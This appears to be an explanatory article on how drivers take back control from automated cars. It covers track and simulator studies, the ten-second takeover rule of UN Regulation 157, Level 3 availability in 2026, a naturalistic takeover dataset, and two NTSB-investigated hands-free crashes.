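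Some simulator results are more encouraging. In a 2017 study of 75 drivers, cited by Pipkorn and colleagues, Louw and colleagues varied how much of the road people could see while the simulated car drove itself. Those who had seen less took longer to resume control but started to avoid the collision no later. Drivers seem to have timed their avoidance mainly by how urgent the danger had become, as they do in manual driving. Those who crashed had acted late relative to the danger, but they had not necessarily been slow to take over.

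Simulated Level 2 driving can also delay responses without any transfer of control. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people who supervised the automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and closer to a collision, than people who drove manually. Most manual drivers acted before the hazard became urgent. This result fits the idea that supervision weakens anticipation while the automation is on, but the study did not test whether the effect lasts after the drive.

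### Why the results differ

Much of the difference between simulator and track results may come from when the warning arrives. Suppose a driver needs three seconds to put down a phone, take the wheel and switch off the automation. If the warning and the obstacle appear together, seven seconds before a collision, this driver has four seconds left to avoid it, while a manual driver has all seven. The experiment would show that automation delays the response, even if both drivers were equally good once they had control. In the track studies, the warning came before the obstacle was visible, so drivers had time to get ready.

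Real danger and real motion may matter too. People in a simulator know they cannot be hurt, and many simulators do not let them feel the car brake or lean. One comparison that Pipkorn and colleagues cite found that people took 1.4 seconds longer to resume control in a simulator than on a real road. But realism cannot explain why people crashed in one track study and not in the next, because both used the same track and inflatable car. Nobody has yet run the same experiment in a simulator and on a track, which Pipkorn recommends as the next step.

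People also leave things to the automation in a real car on a real road. *Do you trust me?* describes drivers who spent a couple of hours in a car that appeared to drive itself. Most did not intervene when it manoeuvred to avoid a suddenly revealed hazard, which was reasonable because the car was already responding. The researchers inferred that the drivers trusted the car, but did not ask them.

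Holding the wheel made no visible difference when an obstacle lay ahead. It may help more when the car steers wrongly, because the driver can feel the wheel turn. In a lane-drift experiment that Pipkorn discusses, drivers who ignored reminders to look at the road had to grab the wheel and switch the system back on, and this requirement helped. It demanded more of drivers than the reminders on the Swedish track, which were only to keep hold of the wheel.

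The type of conflict also matters because it determines what the driver expects the car to do. In a silent failure, the automation stops handling the situation without warning. Engineers often distinguish a system fault from an obstacle the system was never designed to detect, but in both cases a driver who doesn't know the manual in detail sees only that the car isn't slowing down.

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues used a simulator to study how drivers respond when adaptive cruise control fails without warning. When the vehicle ahead braked and the system did not respond, drivers braked later than people using ordinary cruise control, which never reacts to other vehicles. They still braked sooner when the situation was more urgent. The researchers tested whether the delay arose because drivers expected the system to slow the car or because supervising it made them less alert. Both explanations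 could reproduce the delay, so a late reaction alone does not prove that drivers expected the system to brake.

Expectation would, however, explain the difference between these drivers and the 15 on the Swedish track, who also used adaptive cruise control. Because the system normally brakes for the vehicle ahead but never steers, drivers have a reason to wait when that vehicle slows down, but not when they need to steer around an obstacle. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two experiments also differed in their setting and drivers.

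### What half an hour does to practice

A single half-hour drive cannot erase a skill that someone has used for 25 years, so the crashes on the Swedish track are not evidence of deskilling, although people often bring up Bainbridge's ironies of automation when they discuss them. The good performance among the cones is not evidence against deskilling either, because fourteen minutes without steering cannot show what happens after five years of much less steering.

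Even within a single day, longer spells of automation may make people drive worse afterwards. Pipkorn and colleagues review two simulator studies that found this, one comparing 10 minutes of automation with an hour and the other 25 minutes with 50. Over such periods, tiredness is a more plausible cause than lost skill. A third simulator study compared about 5 minutes with 20 and found no such effect, in line with the road-work result.

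More practice at emergency braking or swerving would probably have done little for most of the 21 drivers who crashed. They already knew how to steer round an object, and being able to do it faster doesn't help a driver who is still waiting for the car to act. They would have needed to recognise sooner that the car was not going to act. They were told in the half-hour lesson that this could happen, but they didn't practise dealing with it, and they then spent 30 minutes on the track in a car that handled everything.

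In that sense, supervising a car is also practice, mostly at not intervening. An average driver who used automation as much as the people in the AAA Foundation's study would get about 260 hours of this practice a year, roughly 500 times as much as the drivers in these experiments got. Her car would probably make more mistakes than the XC90 did on an empty track, and having to correct them would remind her to stay ready. With a car that made fewer mistakes, she would get fewer reminders and might be less prepared for the mistakes that remained.

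## Ten seconds to take back control: the rule for Level 3 cars

In the Swedish track tests, nobody crashed when a takeover request came at least nine seconds before the obstacle, which is encouraging for Level 3 cars. UN Regulation No. 157 sets the terms of the handover for cars that drive themselves on motorways. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts to bring itself to a stop. People often describe this as giving the driver ten seconds to take over, but the rule doesn't guarantee that the road will stay clear for that long.

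### The text in force

The regulation took effect in January 2021 and at first covered speeds of up to 60 km/h (37 mph), which in practice meant traffic jams. A revised version, in force since 4 January 2023, raised the limit to 130 km/h (81 mph). *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) allows the system to operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. A car that drives itself faster than 60 km/h must also be able to change lanes on its own to reach a safe stopping place.

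The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States or China. It also lists amendments up to January 2026, but these do not seem to have changed the ten-second rule. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) summarises the first four supplements to the revised version, which cover topics such as data recording, electrical interference, restarting the engine and lane changes. A further supplement, on cars that cross between territories, goes to a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

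Carmakers may soon have a second route to approval. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt systems approved under those rules from Regulation 157.

### From the request to the stop

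If the reason for a takeover request is foreseeable, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the request early enough to stop completely before that point even if the driver never responds. If the reason is unexpected, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, or if the system has a fault, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem.

The car must keep driving while it waits for the driver to take over. It may slow down, but it must not stop unless the situation requires it. The request starts with a visual signal and a sound, a vibration or both. Anything the driver was watching on the car's own screen must switch off at once. Within four seconds, the warning must become stronger and include something the driver can feel.

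If the driver still does not respond, the car begins what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre, at least ten seconds after the request started. It turns on the hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared (0.41 g). It should stop wherever the risk is lowest, for example on the hard shoulder, but it may have to stop in its own lane. The system then switches off, and the driver can't use it again until the engine is restarted.

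Ten seconds is a minimum, so a carmaker may let the car wait longer. The one exception to this minimum is that the car may begin to stop immediately after a severe failure, such as a loss of electrical power or a burst tyre.

The car must also check throughout the drive that somebody is there to take over. It has to issue a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. To count as available, the driver must have given at least two different signs, such as blinking and moving the head, within the past 30 seconds. When the driver no longer counts as available, the car gives a separate warning, and if that continues for 15 seconds it must issue a takeover request. If a driver loses consciousness just after giving the required signs, the car could meet the rule and still drive on for 55 seconds (30 + 15 + 10) before it began to stop. At 130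 km/h that is almost two kilometres. A good camera would probably notice closed eyes much sooner, and the car is still steering and braking during those 55 seconds.

### What the car must do in a sudden emergency

The regulation requires the car to handle sudden emergencies itself. It defines an imminent collision risk as one that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared (0.51 g). The car must then brake, as hard as it can if necessary, or swerve, or do both. It may swerve out of its lane only if it can sense the traffic around it well enough and if swerving is at least as safe for its occupants as braking. The system may also block attempts to switch it off until the danger has passed, and it must carry on driving afterwards.

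If the obstacle is stationary, this point is one stopping distance before it. At 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second), braking at 5 metres per second squared takes 36.1² / (2 × 5) = 130 metres, which the car would cover in 3.6 seconds without braking. At 60 km/h, the figures are 28 metres and 1.7 seconds. A driver who first had to put down a book would have little chance of doing anything useful in that time.

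The requirement for vehicles that cut in is even more exacting. The car must avoid the collision if, as the other vehicle crosses into its lane,

time to collision > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The first term is the time to collision at which braking at 6 metres per second squared is just enough, and the second allows the car 0.35 seconds to react. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.2 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. The other vehicle must also have been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds and must hold its speed.

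The car must also be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which the system operates, and avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can. At up to 60 km/h, it must avoid a pedestrian who walks across in plain view. For other conflicts, the regulation requires the car to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, but not to avoid every collision. The automated system must not switch itself off in response to a difficult situation.

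The experiments that first caused concern about takeovers mostly assumed a less capable car than Regulation 157 requires. In the 2013 simulator study by Gold and colleagues, the driver had to avoid the obstacle, whereas a car approved under the regulation would have to stop by itself for a stationary vehicle in its lane. In her thesis, Pipkorn attributes the difference between simulator results and her own partly to different assumptions about what the automation can do.

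### Ten seconds in metres

In the following example, a driver is reading on her phone when the car asks her to take over. The times of her actions are invented, but the three seconds she takes to make her first deliberate movement of the controls is close to the average in experiments. The car keeps a constant speed.

| Time since the request | What happens | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
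|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | She looks up at the dashboard | 17 m | 36 m |
| 2 s | She puts down the phone | 33 m | 72 m |
| 3 s | She takes the wheel and starts to steer | 50 m | 108 m |
| 4 s | The warning must be stronger by now if she has not responded | 67 m | 144 m |
| 6 s | She has checked the mirrors and the traffic ahead | 100 m | 217 m |
| 10 s | The car may start to stop if she has not responded | 167 m | 361 m |

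If the driver never responds, the car starts braking ten seconds after the request to take over. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, it stops 201 metres after the request if it was travelling at 60 km/h, and 524 metres after it at 130 km/h. A car approaching the end of the motorway at 130 km/h must therefore make the request more than half a kilometre beforehand, or earlier if it brakes more gently.

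At high speed, the car often can't give the driver ten seconds' notice of an unexpected obstacle. If its sensors first detected the obstacle at 200 metres, the car would be 12 seconds away at 60 km/h but only 5.5 seconds away at 130 km/h. At the higher speed, it would have to deal with the obstacle itself, whether or not it also asked the driver to take over.

The driver in the table takes control after three seconds and finishes looking around after six. At 130 km/h, she drives 108 metres in between and is in charge of the car throughout. The regulation does not let the system drop back to a form of Level 2 when it switches off. Automatic emergency braking stays on, and the car may correct her steering with gradually decreasing force while she gets used to steering again, but otherwise she drives by hand.

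### How long drivers take

Researchers originally wanted to know how late a car could ask its driver to take back control. Gold and colleagues found that drivers given five seconds decided sooner than those given seven, but generally responded worse. A fast response therefore did not show that a driver had taken over well.

In a 2017 simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing dangerous lay ahead. Under Regulation 157, the car would have started braking to a stop before the slowest of them took over. But they were under no time pressure and had no warning that grew stronger after four seconds, so the upper figure is a poor measure of how fast they could have acted.

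In 2019 Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, and the averages from individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79. Drivers generally took over sooner when

- the situation was more urgent
- they were not holding a device such as a phone or tablet
- they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment.

Drivers take over faster when a situation seems urgent, just as they brake faster, so takeover times partly reflect how much time drivers thought they had. The experiment with the longest average may simply have been the least urgent. But holding a phone adds a task, because the driver has to put it somewhere. The regulation requires the car's own screen to go blank, but it can't blank a phone. Drivers did better after they had already done one takeover, which suggests that training could help, though they may also have learned to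 expect another request.

The newest review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), covers 100 articles. The researchers warn against designing for the average driver, because takeover times are skewed, with many fairly quick drivers and a long tail of slow ones. In one experiment they tabulate, by Körber and colleagues (2016), dense traffic added about a second to the takeover time, while a phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds. Age made no significant difference. In another, by Yoon and colleagues (2019), adding a sound to a purely visual request shortened the takeover time by a little under half a second.

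The slowest group in that table was older drivers who were reading, from a 2018 study by a team led by Li. They took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times follow a log-normal distribution, which is common for skewed data, about one in 80 would need more than ten seconds. That is few enough for the minimum risk manoeuvre to be a reasonable fallback where stopping is safe, but too many if the car often needs the driver to take over and stops in a fast lane when they don't respond in time.

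Liang and colleagues also compare these experiments with 1,143 takeovers that four companies recorded in real cars, which took 1.14 seconds on average. The gap more likely reflects who was driving than a difference between simulators and real cars, which is their explanation. The companies were testing prototypes with drivers who were paid to watch the road, while an owner may be halfway through a film.

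The reviewers propose that cars should adapt the time budget to the driver by predicting how long this driver needs in this situation and adding a buffer. They argue that results improve as the budget rises above the time a driver needs, but get worse again if it becomes much too long. The evidence for the improvement is good, but the evidence for the later decline is weaker. Some studies found only that extra time stopped helping. Drivers may plausibly treat a very early request as a false alarm, but that concerns how they interpret the signal, not how much time they have. Regulation 157 would already permit such a budget, provided that the car normally waited at least ten seconds before beginning to stop.

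### Hands on the wheel and eyes elsewhere

Researchers define takeover time in different ways. One common measure ends when the driver first touches the controls, for example by putting a hand on the wheel. Liang and colleagues prefer to end it at the first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake more than a tenth of the way. They cite two studies in which the time drivers took to get their hands and feet into position barely changed between scenarios. If drivers grab the wheel at much the same speed whatever lies ahead, researchers can learn little from that time about whether drivers have understood the situation.

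Even a deliberate input can come too early. A driver may swerve away from an obstacle before checking whether another car is alongside, and a researcher who recorded only the takeover time would rate this response as excellent because it was fast.

Pipkorn tested drivers on public roads in a car that appeared to drive itself and then asked them to take over. All of them responded, but for up to 15 seconds after the request they looked at the road ahead less than they did in manual driving. They looked at the instrument panel, put their hands on the wheel, switched off the automation and moved their feet to the pedals, in an order that varied from person to person.

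Some of these glances were necessary. Drivers need to find out what they have to do, and checking a mirror is hardly careless, even though it takes their eyes off the road ahead. Reduced attention also doesn't mean no attention. Still, several drivers looked mainly away from the road just after the request, and 15 seconds of reduced attention is longer than the ten seconds after which the car may begin to stop. A car at 130 km/h travels about 540 metres in 15 seconds, and the driver could be in control for most of that distance.

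Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) tried to separate what makes a takeover fast from what makes it good in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*. They put 57 drivers through nine takeovers each on a simulated motorway with a 100 km/h limit and traffic ranging from none to 20 vehicles per kilometre. While the car drove, participants watched a moving blue box and pressed a button when it reached a set position or, in the harder versions, returned to where it had been one or two steps earlier. The request to take over came seven seconds before the car would have run into a crash scene, and the driver had to change lanes.

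The researchers measured two things with questionnaires and eye tracking. Situation awareness is how well the driver perceives the traffic, understands it and can tell what will happen next. Spare capacity is the driver's capability minus the demands of the task:

spare capacity = task capability − task demand

They then tested how much each of these improved a computer model's predictions of the takeovers, compared with using only facts such as the driver's age, experience and driving style. Drivers with better situation awareness responded sooner, particularly in their more reflex-like movements. Spare capacity mattered more overall for the quality of the takeover, which included the car's path and how satisfied and safe the driver felt.

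The distinction is useful in principle. A driver who looks up and sees a blocked lane may know what is happening and still be unable to change lanes between two lorries. More information would not help her much, but more time or a lower speed might, because either would reduce the demands on her.

The experiment is weaker evidence for cause and effect. Participants filled in the questionnaire after each takeover, so those who had just handled one badly might well have rated it as more demanding. They also knew, nine times in a row, that a request would come within about a minute, unlike a driver who has been watching films on the motorway for an hour. The analysis left out 16 takeovers in which the participant either took control before the request or forgot to press the button that switches modes, as real drivers could too.

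Regulation 157 partly accounts for the fact that holding the wheel is not enough. If the driver responds to a request to take over just by taking hold of the wheel, the car must confirm that she is attentive before it hands over control. She counts as attentive if she looks mainly at the road ahead, looks in the mirrors, or turns her head towards the driving task. But she can also take control without first looking at the road. She can press the off switch, in which case the car only has to make sure that she is holding the wheel, or she can brake or accelerate with her hands on the wheel.

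A driver who spots something the car has missed must be able to overrule it at once. If the car had to check her gaze first, a camera that misread it could lock her out. But immediate control also lets a flustered driver take over before she knows what is around her.

### Level 3 cars on sale in late 2026

The regulation has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h for nearly four years, but carmakers have mostly retreated from Level 3 since then. According to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, three models offered it in Germany in early 2026: the BMW 7 Series at up to 60 km/h, and the Mercedes S-Class and EQS at up to 95 km/h (59 mph). Both companies then decided to drop it.

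BMW left its Level 3 system, Personal Pilot L3, out of the 7 Series facelift in spring 2026. BMWBlog reports that the option had cost €5,110 and did not work in construction zones, in rain or below 3°C. According to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026), BMW and Mercedes both seem to have concluded that the technology is expensive and works in too few situations. BMW's head of development said in March that there was not yet enough demand to make Level 3 profitable, and Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026).

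Mercedes had been the only company to sell a Level 3 system for private cars in the United States, where it arrived in late 2023. In *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, Dnistran describes its withdrawal in January 2026 as temporary. The facelifted S-Class has an advanced Level 2 system there instead. Mercedes told WardsAuto that it was working on a later Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph, the limit in Regulation 157.

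A private buyer in Germany or the United States therefore probably cannot order a new Level 3 car in late 2026. The EQS is the least certain case. In April, S&P Global expected it to lose the system in a facelift during the year. Existing owners can presumably still use their systems where the law allows.

China has gone further with approvals, but not with sales to the public. Models from Changan and BAIC have had conditional approval since December 2025, and a ministry official said in October that a second round of trials is under way, according to 中华网's *L3自动驾驶第二批准入试点进行中 从“个案破冰”到“体系验证* (2026). According to 新浪汽车's *工信部公布首批L3级自动驾驶车型准入许可，两款车暂不面向个人销售* (2026), an automated summary of social-media posts, the Changan is limited to 50 km/h on congested expressways in Chongqing and the BAIC to 80 km/h on set roads in Beijing. The summary adds that fleet operators run the cars and the public can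 only hail rides in them. If so, the person who answers the takeover request works for the operator, so these cars are a poor guide to how owners would behave.

| Company | Position in late 2026 | Planned next step |
|---|---|---|
| BMW | Dropped from the 7 Series | Return if it becomes profitable |
| Mercedes | Dropped from the S-Class | System for up to 130 km/h, no date |
| Changan, BAIC | Conditional approval in China, restricted roads | Second round of trials under way |
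| Volkswagen | Test permit in Hefei, China | Deliveries in 2027 |
| BYD | Test permit for up to 120 km/h in China | Sales possible in 2028 |
| General Motors | Not yet on sale | 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ |

Lambert (2026) reports Volkswagen's plans in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*. BYD announced its permit on 2 December, and TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reports that a senior executive had mentioned 2028 as a possible date for commercial use. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, reports that General Motors intends to extend its system from the Escalade to its large petrol SUVs and pickups but has given no date.

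China will also have a binding standard from 1 July 2027. It covers Level 3 as well as Level 4, where the car no longer relies on a driver as a fallback. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) lists interaction between the car and its user among the standard's subjects.

### Whether ten seconds is enough

One argument for the rule is that ten seconds is more than three times as long as the average takeover. All of Pipkorn's drivers responded to takeover requests, both on the track and in real traffic. If a driver is asleep, ill or very slow, the car keeps driving and then stops. The car must also brake by itself in a sudden emergency, so the driver should not face the worst situation in the simulator experiments, where an obstacle was five seconds away and the driver had to deal with it alone. These requirements follow Bainbridge's advice to leave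 fast failures to the machine and slow ones to the person.

The ten-second rule gives more protection to a driver who does nothing than to one who acts too soon. When the driver takes control, the ten seconds end and the car withdraws most of its help. A driver who is startled by the alarm, grabs the wheel after two seconds and presses the off switch loses the other eight seconds, which she may have needed to look around. Experiments that use a short takeover time as a measure of good performance would rank her among the best.

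This problem would be fairly easy to reduce. Carmakers could tell drivers that they have time and should look before they take the wheel. The regulation also already permits a car to keep helping with the steering for some seconds after the handover. Requiring a glance at the road before every takeover would be harder, because a driver may need to overrule the car.

The rule also depends on the car detecting every situation that calls for a handover, because it will not issue a request for a problem it misses. A Level 3 driver is allowed to look away, so she is less likely to catch the problem herself than the Swedish drivers, over a quarter of whom hit the obstacle even though they were supposed to be supervising. How often the car misses a problem depends on its engineering, not on the length of the countdown.

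Stopping is safer than carrying on without a driver, but it isn't always safe. A car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle for everyone behind it, and drivers are slow to recognise that a car ahead is stationary because they seldom meet one there. This is presumably why the regulation requires any car that drives itself above 60 km/h to be able to change lanes. Even then, there may be no gap in the traffic or no hard shoulder.

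Ten seconds is probably enough for a planned handover on a quiet motorway, and it is more than enough at traffic-jam speeds. The evidence is much weaker at 130 km/h, which the rule now allows. The fastest system on sale in Germany worked only up to 95 km/h, so owners there have never had to take over from an approved car at 130. The experiments also tested people who had been driving by hand until that day. The regulation requires the car to check whether the driver is awake, belted in and, in some cases, looking at the road, but these checks can't measure how well someone still drives after several years of letting the car do it.

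## Takeovers and crashes on public roads

In experiments, researchers decide when a takeover happens and what the driver is doing beforehand, whereas on public roads people take over in their own cars, for their own reasons, and sometimes after years of using the system. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 such takeovers from Level 2 cars into a dataset called ADAS-TO.

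The 364 drivers are not typical motorists. Their cars carried equipment running openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai that enthusiasts add to ordinary cars. The researchers recorded some of the clips while driving around Tampa, Florida, and openpilot users contributed the rest. In about two thirds of the clips, the carmaker's own system was driving and openpilot was only recording.

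Each clip covers the ten seconds before the system disengaged and the ten seconds after. It combines video of the road with data on speed, steering, pedals and the vehicle ahead. The clips include no video of the driver and no measure of how well that person drives by hand or how much practice they have had, so they can't show whether automation has made anyone worse at takeovers.

Most takeovers were unrelated to danger. Drivers took over to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light. Wang and Zhou excluded these and analysed the 6,206 takeovers in which the car continued in its lane. Sorting the clips took some judgement. When the team labelled 325 of them again without seeing the first labels, the two sets agreed in 79 per cent of cases.

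### Who acted first

In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds. Pressing the brake commonly switches the system off, so acting first is little evidence that the driver foresaw a problem.

The figure mainly shows that drivers started most of these takeovers themselves. In the remaining third, the driver may have pressed a cancel button first or the system may have switched itself off, and the recordings don't always show which. Either way, these takeovers differ from those in the typical experiment, where the driver takes over in response to a signal.

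### Why the danger often grew after the takeover

In 2,031 events, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of these, the minimum time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. This alone does not show that drivers made things worse by taking over, because the gap was already shrinking.

But a gap that is already closing goes on closing until the brakes take hold, and time to collision can keep falling even when the driver brakes well. If s is the gap, c the closing speed and b the amount by which the rear car is slowing faster than the front one, then

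rate of change of time to collision = −1 + (s × b) / c²

Without braking, time to collision falls by one second every second. It starts to rise only when the braking deceleration b exceeds c²/s, where c is the closing speed and s is the gap. The driver needs only half that deceleration, c²/(2s), to avoid a collision.

Suppose a driver takes control 30 metres behind another car while closing at 10 metres per second, and immediately decelerates at 2 metres per second squared (0.2 g) more than the car in front.

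| Time since braking began | Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m | 10 m/s | 3.0 s |
| 1 s | 21 m | 8 m/s | 2.6 s |
| 2 s | 14 m | 6 m/s | 2.3 s |
| 3 s | 9 m | 4 m/s | 2.3 s |
| 4 s | 6 m | 2 m/s | 3.0 s |
| 5 s | 5 m | 0 m/s | No collision course |

This driver reacted instantly, braked gently and stopped closing with five metres to spare. The takeover would still count towards the 78.5 per cent.

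Drivers also tend to step in when a situation is getting worse, so the seconds after a takeover will often be more dangerous than the seconds before, whatever the driver does. Among all 3,827 events with enough data, including those where the gap was not closing at the handover, the share was 62.5 per cent. Wang and Zhou had no group of manual drivers approaching similar gaps, and they acknowledge they cannot tell what would have happened if the system had stayed on.

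The danger continues after the driver takes control. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged. About three quarters of the closing conflicts ended within five seconds. Carmakers therefore have good reason to keep automatic emergency braking ready during those seconds.

### How hard drivers braked

Few of these takeovers called for an emergency response. Drivers braked harder than 0.51 g within three seconds in only 85 (1.5 per cent) of the 5,781 takeovers above walking pace. Taking over from a Level 2 car therefore gives drivers about as little practice at full braking as ordinary driving does, though it does let them practise noticing when the car isn't handling the situation.

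The drivers seem to have been fairly good at this. Wang and Zhou fitted a formula in which braking increases with looming to how drivers braked after taking over. They then calculated how a driver who followed this formula would have braked just before each takeover. The more the actual looming exceeded what this braking would have produced, the more likely the driver was to take over in the next quarter of a second.

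This suggests that people took over when the car braked later than they would have. The evidence is modest, since adding this measure only raised the accuracy of the researchers' takeover predictions from 0.756 to 0.765, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The researchers also reviewed 749 of the more dangerous takeovers by hand. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the vehicle ahead was visible on the video but missing, late or wrong in the car's recorded data, which would look like a silent failure to the driver.

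In all these clips, however, the system disengaged, so the collection is unlikely to include drivers who never took over. The best evidence about those drivers comes from crash investigations.

### Two crashes without a takeover

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at motorway speed in separate crashes eight days apart, killing three people in total. Both cars were using the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, which works only on certain mapped motorways. A camera on the steering column checks whether the driver is looking ahead. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs both crashes from the cars' own records.

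| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 24 February, 9:48 pm | 3 March, 3:16 am |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph (roadworks) |
| Time the hazard was in view | About 12 s | About 5 s, if no other car hid it |
| Driver's gaze in the last 5 s | 4 s on the central screen, 1 s on the road | Towards the windscreen, probably at a phone |
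| Alerts to look at the road | 29 s and 8 s before impact | 26 s before impact |
| Braking or steering by the driver | None | None |
| Automatic emergency braking | None | None |

Drivers may fail to avoid crashes like these because they are not looking, expect the car to act, or respond badly. Practising emergency manoeuvres would mainly help with bad responses.

### San Antonio: a driver reading the map

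The driver in San Antonio was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. A Honda with a very drunk driver had stopped in the middle lane, and investigators could not establish why. The road was straight and lit, and at least some of the Honda's lights were probably on.

Avoiding the Honda was harder than the 12 seconds it was in view might suggest, because it is not obvious from a distance that a car is stationary. Laboratory work suggests that people notice looming, the growth of an object's image as it gets closer, at about 0.003 radians per second. At 74.7 mph, a driver with that threshold would start to see a car 1.8 metres wide grow from about 140 metres away, 4.2 seconds before impact. Braking at 0.7 g from that speed takes 81 metres, so a driver who relied on looming alone would have had about 1.8 seconds to reach the brake. That was tight but feasible,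 and the driver of a Chevrolet further ahead had managed to change lanes in time.

There is very strong evidence that the Ford driver in San Antonio wasn't watching the road. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at it three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. (Another passage in the NTSB report gives a total of only 0.4 seconds.) Drivers in the crash recordings who looked up at a looming vehicle took about 0.4 seconds on average to brake, and by then he had already looked away again.

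The camera's timer measured only how long the driver looked away from the road without a break. It triggered an alert after five seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road reset it. The system therefore classed him as attentive up to the crash, although he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

The driver may have trusted the car to manage while he read the map. The NTSB takes this view and calls it overreliance on automation. This differs from the expectation mismatch on the Swedish test track, because nothing suggests that he saw the Honda and waited for the car to brake. He told police he had seen only "a black thing".

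That is plausible, since he had bought the car new, had driven it nearly 12,000 miles and went back to the screen after two alerts. But people also read navigation screens while driving by hand. The investigation cannot show that he would have looked up sooner in a car without BlueCruise.

If he trusted the car to stop, reading the owner's manual would not have fully corrected that belief. Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because it might otherwise brake for signs and bridges. The manual warned that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system but did not mention this limit.

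The driver did not respond, so there is no evidence that he responded badly. He may have lost the habit of checking the road after months of using BlueCruise, but nobody recorded how he drove before he bought the car.

### Philadelphia: a phone, alcohol and 72 mph

The Philadelphia crash is harder to interpret. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of a motorway, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Both men died when the Ford hit the Elantra. The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver to be impaired. Her blood also contained the active ingredient of cannabis. Prosecutors later charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case had no trial date.

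According to the car's records, she looked towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. But a single image, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding a dark, rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators sat a man in the same position in another Mach-E and asked him to look at a phone held there. The system consistently recorded that he was looking at the road.

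She was therefore probably not looking at the road, though the evidence is less direct than in San Antonio. Her phone records show no call or text at the time, but investigators could not examine the phone for other activity. Alcohol is an alternative explanation, because a drunk driver can look straight at a stopped car and fail to recognise the danger.

She told police that the car was in "auto drive", which suggests that she was leaving the driving to it. Her statement does not show that she saw the Elantra and waited for her car to brake. Like the driver in San Antonio, she made no emergency manoeuvre, so there is none to assess.

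Her speed also left her little time. At 71 mph, a driver who saw the Elantra as soon as it came into view and braked at 0.7 g had about 2.7 seconds to reach the pedal and still stop in time. At the 45 mph limit, the same driver would have had 6.5 seconds. She may have had less than 2.7 seconds, because a car ahead had swerved round the stopped vehicles shortly before and may have hidden them from her. The Ford's main record of the traffic ahead began only two seconds before impact, too late to show whether it had.

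A drunk person using a phone at this speed might well have crashed in any car. Automation may still have contributed, because it is easier to hold a phone in front of your face when the car keeps itself in its lane. The crash is weak evidence about how automation affects sober, attentive drivers, and no evidence about lost skill.

### What the investigators recommended

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction due to overreliance on the system. For the Philadelphia crash, it cited impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction due to overreliance on and misuse of the system. It also ruled out unfamiliarity with the system as a factor in both crashes. That conclusion is too strong for Philadelphia, because investigators could not determine how much the driver had used the car.

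None of the six new recommendations asks drivers to train or practise. Three ask NHTSA to require

- driver monitoring that adds up short glances away and can tell a phone from the road
- recorders that store what the automation was doing before a crash
- automatic notification of the carmaker after a serious crash.

Two of the recommendations are for Ford, which should improve its driver monitoring, keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and stop drivers from setting the speed so far above the limit. The last is for the US Department of Transportation, which should issue general guidelines on Level 2 systems.

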